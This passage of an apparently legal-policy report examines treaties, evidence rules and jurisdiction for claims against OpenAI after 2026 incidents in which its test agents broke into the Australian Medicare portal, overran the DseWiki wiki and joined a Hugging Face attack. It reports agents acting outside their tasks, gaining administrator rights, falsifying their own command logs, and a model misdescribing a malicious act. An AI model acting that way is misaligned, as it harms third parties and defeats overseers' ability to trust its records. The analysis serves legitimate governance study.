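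Critics also think the safeguards are weak. Police powers are subject to the conditions in each state's own law, which must protect human rights in line with the state's international obligations. Some states have accepted few of these. Governments can also order whoever holds the data to keep a preservation order secret. The Global Network Initiative's *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention* objects that key definitions were left open, so that later negotiations will settle many of the most important questions. Civil society groups may have little say in them. In January 2026, governments failed to agree on rules for outside groups at the meetings of member states, as described by Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*

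Defenders of the convention point to its grounds for refusal. A state need not help if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request aims to punish someone for their political opinions, ethnicity or religion. It may also refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law. No part of the convention may be read as permitting the suppression of human rights. Just Security, a US law and policy journal, adds that a coalition of democracies largely determined the final text and kept out the speech offences that Russia, China, Iran and India had wanted.

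These protections depend on the government that receives the request. They help a dissident whose data is in a country willing to refuse, but do very little when two repressive governments cooperate. The Budapest Convention, however, is broader on paper than the UN convention, because its evidence rules cover any crime, with no minimum sentence. Fidler (2025), in *Procedure as Substance in the UN Cybercrime Convention*, considers the two treaties similar in substance and thinks their procedural differences may matter more. For example, a non-European state that did not help negotiate the Budapest Convention can join only with the unanimous consent of its members, whereas the UN convention is open to every state.

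Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating a protocol to the UN convention, and some want new offences involving AI. China has proposed making it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI. Its proposal would also make companies liable for supplying technical support, advertising or payment services if they knew or should have known that criminals were using them. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI, extremism, public disorder and many other subjects. The EU, the United Kingdom, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint, and the United Kingdom wants states to show first that the convention and other existing treaties leave a gap.

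Anjum and Abdalla agree, arguing that the convention already applies to crimes committed with new technology and that using AI does not turn an act into a new kind of crime. That is right when a person tells an agent to hack a hospital. The case is harder when an agent does so without being asked, and neither the Chinese nor the Russian proposal, as Anjum and Abdalla describe them, directly addresses it.

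### Orders sent directly to companies

Mutual legal assistance is slow, so some governments let each other's police go straight to the company that holds the data.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows the United States to make agreements of this kind. American law otherwise forbids providers to give foreign police the content of customers' communications, so the police must go through the US Justice Department. Each agreement lifts that ban for one partner. The agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in October 2022 and the one with Australia in January 2024. Australian authorities can send an order directly to an American provider when they are investigating a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

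The agreement would probably not help in the Medicare case. The Act forbids a partner government to target a "United States person", which includes companies incorporated there, such as OpenAI. The agreement also covers only data that a company holds as a provider of communication, storage or processing services to the public, and an internal test run has no outside user. The basic Australian offence of unauthorised access to restricted data carries at most two years in prison, which is below the threshold.

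If an Australian had used a commercial chatbot to break into the portal and caused serious damage, the police could order the provider to hand over that customer's conversations and account details. CLOUD Act agreements thus help police investigate people who misuse an AI company's product, but not an American AI company itself.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. A judge, or a prosecutor for less sensitive data, can order a provider that offers services in the EU to produce data, wherever the provider stores it, within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. Providers must name an office or representative in the EU to receive these orders, and can be fined up to 2 per cent of their worldwide turnover for ignoring them. An order for the content of communications usually requires a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years, but attacks on information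 systems are a listed exception.

Authorities can use the regulation in proceedings where the suspect is a company, including an American one, but only for certain types of data. It covers communications services, domain name services, and online services for which storing users' data is a defining feature. The logs of an unreleased model on a research task are not data from a service offered in the EU, so an Austrian prosecutor looking into DseWiki would probably still have to ask the US government for them.

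| Route | Status in December 2026 | What police can get | A company's own test logs? | A US company as the suspect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | In force | Whatever the other state's courts will order | Yes | Yes |
| Second Additional Protocol | Four of five ratifications | Mainly subscriber information and traffic data | No | Possible, but of little use |
| US–Australia CLOUD Act agreement | In force since January 2024 | Data a provider holds for its users | No | No |
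| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Applicable since August 2026 | Subscriber, traffic and content data from services offered in the EU | Almost certainly not | Yes |

Only mutual legal assistance, the slowest of the four, can force OpenAI to hand over the records that matter most in the 2026 cases.

### When nobody intended the intrusion

Illegal access is a crime under the Budapest Convention only "when committed intentionally", and the UN convention has the same condition. A court cannot convict an AI agent, so a prosecutor must show that a person, or a company acting through people, had that intent. Nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended an agent to enter the Medicare portal. If nobody did, there may have been no crime in Australia, and Australian police would get no help under the treaties.

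Dual criminality is a less immediate problem than it looks. The main Australian offence requires that a person intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised, and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also requires intentional access without authorisation. The same facts will therefore usually satisfy both laws or neither.

The problem could get worse if the AI legislation Australia plans for 2027 makes it a crime for a company to fail to contain its agents, whatever the company intended. Australian police would then have an offence to investigate, but the United States could object that it has no equivalent crime. American law would soften the effect somewhat. A US court can issue a search warrant for a foreign authority only if the conduct would be a crime in the United States punishable by more than a year in prison, but the statute sets no such condition for an ordinary order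 to produce documents.

The intent requirement need not prevent police cooperation, mainly because the treaties cover investigations as well as trials. Police can ask for help on reasonable suspicion, before they have proved intent, and the proof would be in the company's logs and internal messages. A request would be weak, though, if its own summary of the facts described the intrusion as an accident.

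The exact meaning of "intentionally" also varies between countries, because the Budapest Convention leaves it to national law. In many continental European systems, a person acts intentionally if they see a real possibility of harm and accept it. In Australia, a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. A prosecutor could argue that a company meets the Australian test if it runs thousands of agents and knows that some of them will break into other systems. OpenAI's admitted losses of control would support that argument, but the test depends on what it knew by 18 June, and it reviewed its earlier runs after that date.

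Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, helps less. In Australia, it is an offence to modify data while reckless about whether this will impair a system, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. But the offender must still know that the modification was unauthorised. It is also unclear whether the small test file the agent created on the Medicare server impaired anything.

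The Budapest Convention's rule on poor supervision applies only when a lack of supervision allowed "a natural person", meaning a human being, to commit the offence. It therefore does not cover a company that failed to supervise its AI agent if only the agent broke in. The UN convention leaves out that wording, but it still makes a company liable only for participating in an offence that somebody intentionally committed.

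National law can go further than the treaties. Under Australia's Criminal Code, a court can attribute intent to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. An employee, officer or agent must still carry out the physical act, and an AI agent does not count as an "agent" here. A prosecutor could instead rely on the engineer who started the test run, since Australian law treats a person as causing unauthorised access if their conduct substantially contributed to it. Combining the engineer's act with the company's culture probably makes the best criminal case against OpenAI. No court is known to have applied this argument to an AI agent's actions.

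Police may also find a different crime to investigate. The Budapest Convention requires states to share electronic evidence of any crime, and the UN convention requires it for any serious crime, so police could, for example, investigate someone for deleting logs to obstruct an inquiry. However, the treaties apply only when a crime is suspected, and a state that only wants to impose a civil penalty cannot use them.

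### The Medicare case, request by request

Australia is not publicly known to have asked the United States for criminal assistance over the portal, but such requests are usually confidential. If Australian police pursued the case, they would have to take roughly these steps.

They would start with the evidence in Australia, including the portal's access logs and the file the agent left on the server. They would use this evidence to identify a suspected offence, because they have to name one in every later request.

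Australian police could also ask OpenAI directly. A cooperative company can answer within days, and Smalley and Greig reported that OpenAI promised to work with Australia and said it would send its chief strategy officer to appear before the parliament. But a company that might face charges will choose carefully what it hands over. Police would want the full record of the run, the instructions the agent received, any alerts it triggered, and staff messages about earlier incidents. OpenAI's lawyers may well advise against volunteering the staff messages.

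The police would meanwhile use the 24/7 network to ask the United States to have the logs preserved, which can take hours or a few days. Because OpenAI gave notice late, police had almost no chance to ask for preservation in the first 89 days. A 60-day hold that began on 15 September, when Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability, would have run out on 14 November unless Australia had sent its formal request by then. OpenAI could also dispute whether the American preservation statute, which was written for communications and storage providers, covers records of internal tests.

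The formal request would go from Australia's Attorney-General's Department to the US Justice Department, under an assistance treaty the two countries signed in 1997. American officials would check the request, often sending it back with questions, before asking a US court to order OpenAI to produce the records. OpenAI could challenge the order.

Most of the time is spent waiting for answers to requests for cooperation. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama put the American average at about ten months. In 2014 the committee that oversees the Budapest Convention found that requests normally took between six and 24 months. Both figures are old and reflect ordinary cases, so a request about a prime minister's public complaint might move faster. At the ten-month average, a request sent in mid-November 2026 would be answered in September 2027, about 15 months after the intrusion.

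The United States could also refuse, delay or limit its help. The logs of an unreleased model might contain ways to exploit weaknesses in other systems, and the US government could regard sharing them as a threat to national security. American prosecutors might also want to finish their own case first. If US authorities already held useful material from the Hugging Face attack, the Budapest Convention would allow them to send it to Australia without waiting for a request.

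If the evidence pointed to an individual, Australia could request their extradition. Under the Budapest Convention, the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least a year in both countries, and Australia's basic access offence meets this requirement. A company cannot be extradited, so to prosecute OpenAI, Australia would have to serve it with the charges and, after a conviction, find assets in Australia to pay the fine.

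Even a successful request might not help with compensation. States often supply evidence on condition that it is used only in the criminal case named in the request. Services Australia would probably need American consent before using the same logs to claim its repair costs from OpenAI.

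## Getting an agent's records in civil and regulatory cases

A victim who cannot use the police file has to get the company's records through a civil court or wait for a regulator to publish what it has collected. Courts in many countries can already order a company to disclose documents, but cases about AI agents depend on unusual records, and the company that ran the agent holds nearly all of them.

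### The records a claimant needs

Yao treats the running log of what the user and the agent did as the main evidence, because it can show when the agent left its assigned job. To prove negligence, the claimant must also show what the company knew and which precautions it took. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), which orders OpenAI to produce documents, shows how much an investigator may ask for. Its 16 requests cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, every account and computer system involved, OpenAI's safety measures, and the name of each employee who had raised concerns about the safety of model tests. The state also asked for any notes that agents had left for later versions of themselves.

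| Record | What it can prove | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | What the agent did, and in what order | An agent may be able to falsify it |
| Prompts and instructions | What the company asked for and what it ruled out | Other agents may have given instructions too |
| Chain of thought | Whether the agent's reasoning mentioned that it was out of bounds | It may not reflect how the model reached its decision |
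| Model version and settings | Which safeguards were on, and whether the behaviour recurs | The company may have withdrawn the model |
| Monitoring alerts and staff messages | What the company knew, and when | Lawyers may claim privilege |

Victims have the records of their own systems. Hugging Face used its records to reconstruct roughly 17,600 actions by the agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Few victims have a security team that could do this. Even a perfect reconstruction from the victim's side would not show what the agents' operator had noticed or could have done to stop them.

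### Discovery in American courts

The United States gives claimants the widest access. Before an American civil trial, each side can demand documents from the other and question its staff under oath, a process called discovery. In federal court the material must be relevant, proportionate to the case and not legally privileged, and California's state courts have similar rules. If Helmut Leitner, whose wiki the agents overran, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, he could ask for the agents' transcripts, the alerts they triggered and staff messages about them.

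Leitner would have to file a complaint first, and a federal judge will dismiss a complaint if the facts it alleges do not make the claim plausible. OpenAI's admissions would probably be enough to meet that standard. A victim who suspects an AI agent but does not know whose it was has a harder time, although American judges sometimes allow an early subpoena to an internet provider to identify an unknown defendant.

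Trade secrets rarely block discovery altogether. Judges usually issue a protective order that lets only the other side's lawyers and experts see the most sensitive material. Judges treat user privacy similarly. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, despite the company's privacy objections.

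Legal privilege is a stronger defence against disclosure. If lawyers directed the review in which OpenAI found the Australian breaches, the company may be able to withhold the review's conclusions, but not the underlying logs.

Deleted logs are a more serious problem. A company must start preserving evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it later loses electronic records through carelessness, a federal judge can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The judge can tell a jury to assume the missing records were unfavorable to the company only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. A company therefore normally faces no penalty for logs it routinely deleted before anyone noticed the agent's activity.

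Cost could also limit the records Leitner gets. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, used about $400,000 worth of computing to analyse some 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. Leitner's losses are mostly evenings of unpaid work, so OpenAI could argue that a search on that scale would be disproportionate, and a judge might allow him only a sample.

### Evidence for a case outside the United States

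Leitner might prefer to sue in Austria, where judges have much weaker powers to order a party to produce documents. He could still get American evidence under 28 U.S.C. § 1782, which lets a US federal court order a person or company in its district to produce documents or testify for use in a foreign proceeding.

In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that an applicant can use the statute before the foreign case has begun, as long as the applicant reasonably contemplates it, and need not show that the foreign court could have ordered the same disclosure. Leitner could therefore apply in San Francisco before filing anything in Graz.

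The judge may still refuse. If the company is already a party to the foreign case, the judge will ask why the foreign court cannot order disclosure itself. The judge also considers whether the foreign court would welcome the help, whether the applicant is trying to get round that court's limits on evidence, and how heavy the burden would be. AMD won in the Supreme Court when it sought Intel's documents for a competition complaint to the European Commission. But the Commission had told the American courts that it did not want the help, and the trial court in northern California then denied AMD's application in full. The same trial court would hear an application against OpenAI.

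Section 1782 does not apply to private arbitration. In *ZF Automotive v. Luxshare* (2022), a Hong Kong company wanted documents from a car-parts maker in Michigan for an arbitration it planned to bring in Germany. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the statute covers only bodies that exercise governmental authority. In a companion case, it also refused evidence for an ad hoc tribunal that was to hear a Russian investor's claim against Lithuania. A victim who agrees to arbitrate with an AI company must therefore rely on the arbitrators, who can draw conclusions from a refusal to disclose but cannot themselves force anyone to hand over records.

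The Hague Evidence Convention of 1970 lets a court in one member country request evidence from another. If Services Australia sued OpenAI in Australia, the judge could send a letter of request to the US Justice Department, which would ask a federal court to order OpenAI to produce the records. This usually takes months. Austria has long stayed outside the convention, so an Austrian judge would have to make a similar request as a matter of courtesy between courts.

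Evidence is harder to get when the company is outside the United States. The Hague Evidence Convention lets members refuse requests for pre-trial discovery of documents, and many do, though the United States does not. American judges can sometimes bypass the convention, because the Supreme Court held in 1987 that they may apply American discovery rules to a foreign company under their jurisdiction.

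The company may then face a blocking statute, a law against handing evidence to foreign courts. France makes it a crime to send commercial or technical information abroad for use in foreign proceedings, except through treaty channels. American judges often order production anyway, partly because French prosecutions are rare. China's ban on giving foreign courts data stored in China without official approval is a more serious obstacle.

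European data protection law restricts sending personal data abroad but makes an exception for legal claims, so it is more likely to lead to redacted records than to a refusal to hand them over. It will matter more for commercial agents, whose logs may contain customers' emails and medical details, than for agents on test tasks.

### When a company in the EU refuses to disclose

For defective products, the EU's new Product Liability Directive shifts some of the risk of missing evidence to the company. Under Article 9, a claimant who has made a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It may also require the company to present the material in an understandable form, which would help a claimant facing transcripts of millions of words.

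Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant does not disclose what the court ordered. Even after full disclosure, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

These rules would help an agent's victims, because defendants could no longer safely delete or withhold logs. Like the rest of the directive, though, they do not apply to the 2026 incidents. The Commission also proposed disclosure rules and a presumption of causation for fault-based claims in the AI Liability Directive, but withdrew that proposal in 2025.

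### Incident reports under the AI Act

Regulators can get information without a lawsuit. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (roughly the most powerful models on the market) to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

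The Act doesn't specify a number of days for these reports. The deadlines come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code that OpenAI has signed. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keep its documentation for at least five years.

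The reports must cover the timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). This information would be very useful to a claimant, but the reports go to regulators, who have to protect trade secrets. Leitner could request OpenAI's report under the EU's rules on access to documents, but the Commission could refuse in order to protect commercial interests or a continuing investigation.

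The Commission will not say when it received OpenAI's report on DseWiki. The date matters because OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company confirmed the incident on 5 September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Nobody has said publicly which duty OpenAI was fulfilling. The agents stole nothing, and it is debatable whether thousands of junk pages amount to serious harm to property. The Code's reporting deadlines do not cover a "near miss", its term for a case in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

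Article 55 may not cover these agents. The Next Web points out that Article 55's duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and that OpenAI described the main model in the Hugging Face attack as an internal research model that it never released. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

There are arguments for covering at least some of them. The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and a regulator could say that agents with access to the open web were doing just that, although the Act's definition of such testing was written for a narrower kind of trial. Companies that sign the Code promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle" (text reproduced in Zacherl 2025, *Code of Practice*). The Code also counts versions with few or no safeguards as the same model, so it would cover an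 internal copy of a commercial model even with the safeguards removed, but it might not cover a research model with no public counterpart. The Code cannot extend the Act, so a company that broke this promise would not necessarily have broken the law.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce demands for documents and for access to a model, and it can fine companies that supply incomplete information, so it does not have to rely on what companies choose to report. It would still have to know that an incident had happened, and in the DseWiki case outside researchers found the activity.

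### What investigators got from OpenAI

The most detailed independent evidence about any of the 2026 incidents comes from METR's review of the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board the agents used to coordinate. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They found, among other things, that agents had joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

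The terms of the review would worry a claimant. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions, one of which it had added. A negligence claim would depend heavily on how well the safeguards worked, but the review did not cover that. It also did not cover how far the intrusion went or whether the agents used the same board to attack anyone else. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version. The investigators said that the published report omitted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they flagged.

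On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196. A claimant who accepted only the first batch would have seen less than a quarter of the transcripts OpenAI eventually provided.

The records also had flaws. In at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had run one command while making the log show another. These cases were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones. Agents had also gained administrator rights over the system hosting the message board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board's contents. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way.

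A defendant's lawyer would probably challenge the method as well. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own model and one of the two behind the attack. In one case, the model gave a substantially misleading account of an agent's malicious act. The investigators could not run the other model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

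The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) stressed that the review was a brief look at specific questions and that METR never presented it as an investigation of root causes. For a full investigation, which could take months, METR wants outsiders to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

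State investigators have powers that METR lacked, but California says it got far less than METR did. It served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, Xinhua reported, and sued 47 days later. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Beyond public material, the state says, it received only redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is right, it got little or nothing of what staff wrote to one another, which would be the best evidence of what the company knew.

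Johnson (2026) described the allegation as one of obstruction in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. No judge has decided whether OpenAI's answers were inadequate, and some of the redactions may be legitimate. Alabama's subpoena, for example, lets OpenAI black out privileged passages if it explains each one.

California is now a plaintiff, so it can use discovery, and a judge can punish refusals. Documents it uses at trial will generally become public, so its case may give Leitner and Services Australia better evidence than they could afford to obtain themselves. Alabama's requests are broader, covering every unauthorised intrusion by an OpenAI agent, including the one in the Medicare portal, but states usually keep their investigation files confidential.

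### Neutral investigators, log retention and court experts

One proposal would give neutral investigators a legal right of entry. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* objected to OpenAI's terms and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Compelled access would address a weakness that METR's team acknowledged. The team depends on good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again.

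Under the aviation model, however, federal law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, to keep witnesses frank. Claimants can still use the factual findings of the board's staff, and victims of an AI agent would need at least the same access. An American board would help foreign victims only if its mandate covered harm abroad.

A duty to keep logs would be simpler, and every other route depends on the logs still existing. Under the AI Act, companies will have to keep logs from high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, for at least six months. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that companies investigating an incident must also tell the authorities before altering such a system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Article 55 has no equivalent. Yao would make logging part of the developer's duty of care, so that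 a company could not improve its legal position by recording less.

Long retention would be expensive, and the logs of commercial agents would become a large store of private conversations. Some test logs contain working methods for breaking into other people's systems. But six months may be too short for a victim who learns of an intrusion a year later. A reasonable compromise would be to keep ordinary logs briefly and preserve everything once a company finds that an agent has acted outside its permitted systems. Companies would also have to store the logs where agents cannot change them.

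A court or arbitral tribunal can help protect secrecy by appointing an expert to examine the logs and report the findings without showing them to the other side. Austrian judges regularly appoint experts, and American judges can too. The objection is that this is unfair, because a party cannot properly challenge evidence it has not seen. A better arrangement would let each side's own expert see the logs under a duty of secrecy.

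Qualified experts without ties to the big AI companies are scarce, and their work may be getting harder. One of the Hugging Face investigators wrote that incidents seem to be getting harder to understand faster than AI is improving at helping people understand them (Semafor, *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks*, 2026). In a claim as small as Leitner's, the claimant could easily have to pay the expert more than the damages, unless the court made the company pay the fee in advance.

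## Suing in national courts

Unless OpenAI agrees to arbitrate, only an ordinary civil court can order it to compensate the people behind DseWiki, the German-language wiki its agents overran. Before considering what the agents did, the judge must decide whether the court has jurisdiction over an American company and which country's law applies.

The wiki may have two claimants. One is Helmut Leitner, its Austrian host. Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* also mentions a separate operator, who had spent hours cleaning up and whom the reporters could not reach. The operator's home country is not public. This section begins with the simple case, in which everything is in Austria, and then considers cases in which some elements are in other countries.

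### Suing an American company in Europe

Judges in the EU start from *Regulation (EU) No 1215/2012* (2012), known as the Brussels I Regulation. Its basic rule is that claimants sue a defendant where the defendant is domiciled. For a company, that means the country of its registered office, central administration or main place of business. Under Article 7(2), a claimant in a tort case may instead sue where the harmful event occurred. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this broadly in 1976, after a Dutch grower complained of damage from salt that French mines had dumped into the Rhine. It held that the grower could sue either in France, where the salt entered the river, or in the Netherlands, where it caused the harm.

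If OpenAI were a French company, Leitner could use this rule to sue it in Graz. But Article 7 covers only defendants domiciled in an EU country, and OpenAI's commercial arm is a Delaware company run from San Francisco. For defendants domiciled outside the EU, Article 6 leaves jurisdiction to each EU country's own law.

Austrian law gives Leitner little help. Its special rule for damages claims covers death, injury, loss of liberty and damage to physical objects, and the claimant must sue where the defendant acted, presumably California here. Another Austrian rule lets a claimant sue a foreign company wherever it has assets in Austria, unless they are disproportionately small compared with the claim. Leitner's claim is modest, so a bank account or a few unpaid invoices might be enough. But OpenAI serves European customers through an Irish subsidiary, and the invoices may belong to that company.

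German courts are more open to such cases and will hear a tort claim against a foreign company if the damage took effect in Germany. If the wiki's server turned out to be in Munich, the claimant could probably sue there, even though an Austrian court might dismiss a nearly identical claim over a server in Graz for lack of jurisdiction.

The Irish subsidiary is domiciled in the EU, so Leitner could sue it in Ireland or, under the place-of-harm rule, in Austria. He would have to show that the subsidiary did something wrong, and no public information connects it to the test runs. He also could not use the subsidiary to bring in the American parent, because Article 8 lets a claimant sue several defendants together in one defendant's home court only if the others are also domiciled in the EU.

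European courts do hear cases against OpenAI. In November 2025, a Munich court largely upheld copyright claims by GEMA, the German music collecting society, against two companies in the group, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court's order not to store the song lyrics applies only to infrastructure in Germany, and an appeal is pending, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*. Danish news publishers sued in February 2026 after OpenAI refused to join a mediation arranged by the culture minister (Rønde's *A united Danish media industry takes OpenAI to court* (2026) gives the publishers' account). These cases are a poor guide to the DseWiki claim because they concern products that OpenAI offers to Europeans, and copyright owners can sue in the country whose copyright they say the company infringed.

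Consumers with a contract are also in a better position than strangers, because Article 18 lets them sue a foreign company at home if it directed its business to their country. A woman whose paid AI assistant deletes her photographs could therefore sue its American seller in Vienna, where she lives. A neighbour whose website the same assistant wrecked would have to rely on the assets rule.

The EU may close this gap. *The European Commission Issues Its Report* (2025), published by the European Association of Private International Law (EAPIL), describes the Commission's discussion of extending the regulation to defendants outside the EU. An expert group that first met in May 2026 has both torts and non-EU defendants on its list of topics (EAPIL's *Commission Expert Subgroup on Brussels I bis holds First Meeting* (2026)). Extending the place-of-harm rule to these defendants would give Leitner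 a court in Austria, but it would require new legislation, which is probably years away.

### Where an online wrong does its damage

An Austrian judge who accepted the case would then consult the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II. Under Article 4, the law of the country where the damage occurs governs a tort claim, regardless of where the defendant acted or where the indirect consequences were felt. This applies even if that country is outside the EU. Rome II does not cover privacy claims or a state's liability for acts of state authority, so if an agent had published users' private messages, the judge would have to find the applicable law under Austria's own rules.

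For DseWiki, the place of the damage could be the country of the server, of the operator or of the readers.

The argument for applying the law of the server's country is that the agents changed data stored there. Rome II's preamble places property damage in the country where the property was damaged, and some German courts have treated deleting data as damage to the disk that holds it. On that view the owner of the machine, probably Leitner, has a stronger claim than the operator who did the cleaning. But a server's location can be arbitrary, since a cloud company may keep copies in several countries and move them without telling anyone. In a 2012 trade mark case from Austria, the Court of Justice declined to treat the server's location as the place of the wrongful act because it was too uncertain. That case concerned jurisdiction, but the objection applies equally to choice of law.

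The site's operator lost control of it and spent evenings repairing it in their own country. A defendant would call those evenings an indirect consequence, which judges must ignore under Rome II when deciding which country's law applies. In a case about an Austrian investor who lost money in Germany, the Court of Justice also held that claimants cannot sue at home merely because they felt the loss there.

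The location of readers matters most in cases about reputation, because an insult does its harm through the people who read it. When a Czech company sued in France over a Hungarian director's online comments, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2021) allowed it to claim there for the damage done in France, because people in France could read the comments. Vandalism harms a site before anyone reads it, and DseWiki's readers are not the ones suing, so their location should count least.

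A sensible judge would probably start with the server's location and then check whether it had any real connection to the dispute. If the server was in Leitner's own building, Austrian law would apply. If it was in a rented data centre abroad with no other link to the dispute, the judge could use Rome II's escape clause, which allows a different law when the case is "manifestly more closely connected" with another country, usually the one where the operator runs the site. No European court is known to have decided this point for harm caused by an AI agent, and judges could reasonably disagree.

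When judging a defendant's conduct, an EU court must take account of the safety rules in force where the defendant acted. OpenAI could therefore point out that it had followed California's rules. This would be evidence about its conduct, but Austrian law would still apply.

The Medicare portal case looks easier because the server, the agency and most users are in Australia. Australian courts can hear a claim against a foreign company over damage suffered in Australia, and they apply the law of the place of the tort. OpenAI might argue that the tort took place in San Francisco, where its staff set up and supervised the test. In *Voth v Manildra Flour Mills* (1990), Australia's High Court held that an accountant's negligence took place in Missouri, where he had worked, although his clients lost money in New South Wales, and it halted the Australian case. Services Australia would answer that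 an accountant's advice takes effect only when a client uses it, whereas the agent acted directly on an Australian machine.

### Suing in the United States

An American court can hear a case only if it has personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant. A company is always subject to that power in the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its headquarters. OpenAI is headquartered in California, so it could not dispute personal jurisdiction there, which is the main reason a foreign victim would sue in that state.

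It would be harder to sue a foreign developer in the United States. The claim must arise from something the company itself aimed at the state where the victim sues. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Supreme Court held that injuring someone with ties to a state is not enough. Suppose a developer in Seoul launches an agent to research prices and the agent chooses, on its own, to break into a server in Ohio. The victim will argue that the agent's acts are the company's acts. The company will reply that it aimed nothing at Ohio and did not know the server existed. If the judge accepts that reply, the victim would be left to sue in South Korea. California's law against pleading an AI's autonomy would not settle the matter, because it deals with defences to liability rather than jurisdiction.

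#### Forum non conveniens

A court with jurisdiction may still decline to hear a case. Under the doctrine of forum non conveniens, an American judge can dismiss a suit if a court elsewhere is available and much better placed to hear it. The judge considers where the evidence and witnesses are, which law applies, and how much the local public has at stake. Since *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), a foreign claimant's choice of an American court has carried less weight than an American claimant's, and a claimant cannot defeat dismissal just by showing that the foreign law is less generous.

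The best-known example followed the gas leak of December 1984 at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to an Indian company in which Union Carbide, an American corporation, held just over half the shares. India passed a law making its government the representative of all the victims and sued in New York, arguing that its own courts could not cope with the case. In 1986 Judge John Keenan dismissed the case, mainly because the plant, the witnesses and most of the records were in India. He made the dismissal conditional on Union Carbide accepting the Indian courts' jurisdiction, providing American-style disclosure and paying any judgment reached fairly. The appeal court upheld the dismissal in 1987 but removed the last two conditions. In 1989 Union Carbide settled for $470 million, less than $1,000 for each of the more than half a million people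 whom India eventually recognised as victims.

OpenAI's case for dismissal would be weaker in one respect, because the evidence at Bhopal was near the victims, while the agents' logs and the people who supervised them are in San Francisco. A court might still dismiss a foreign claimant's case. In *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), Scandinavian families sued a Californian company over heart valves that it had designed and made in California. The state's Supreme Court nevertheless approved sending the cases to Norway and Sweden, partly to spare Californian courts many similar claims. OpenAI has alerted more than 100 organisations, so it could also argue that similar claims would congest the courts.

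A dismissal might partly help Leitner. OpenAI would normally have to accept the Austrian court's jurisdiction first, which would solve his original problem. But he would lose American discovery unless the judge made the company promise, as the valve maker had, to hand over documents and make staff available.

Courts in the EU do not have this discretion when the defendant is domiciled in their country. The Court of Justice ruled in 2005 that they may not turn away such a case on the ground that a court outside the EU would be more suitable.

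#### How far American statutes reach

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provided otherwise. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main hacking statute, partly overcomes that presumption because its definition of a protected computer includes machines abroad whose use affects American commerce or communications. Victims can sue if their losses reach $5,000 in a year. The cost of investigating and restoring a system counts, so Services Australia could probably meet the threshold, but it is less clear whether a volunteer's time would count.

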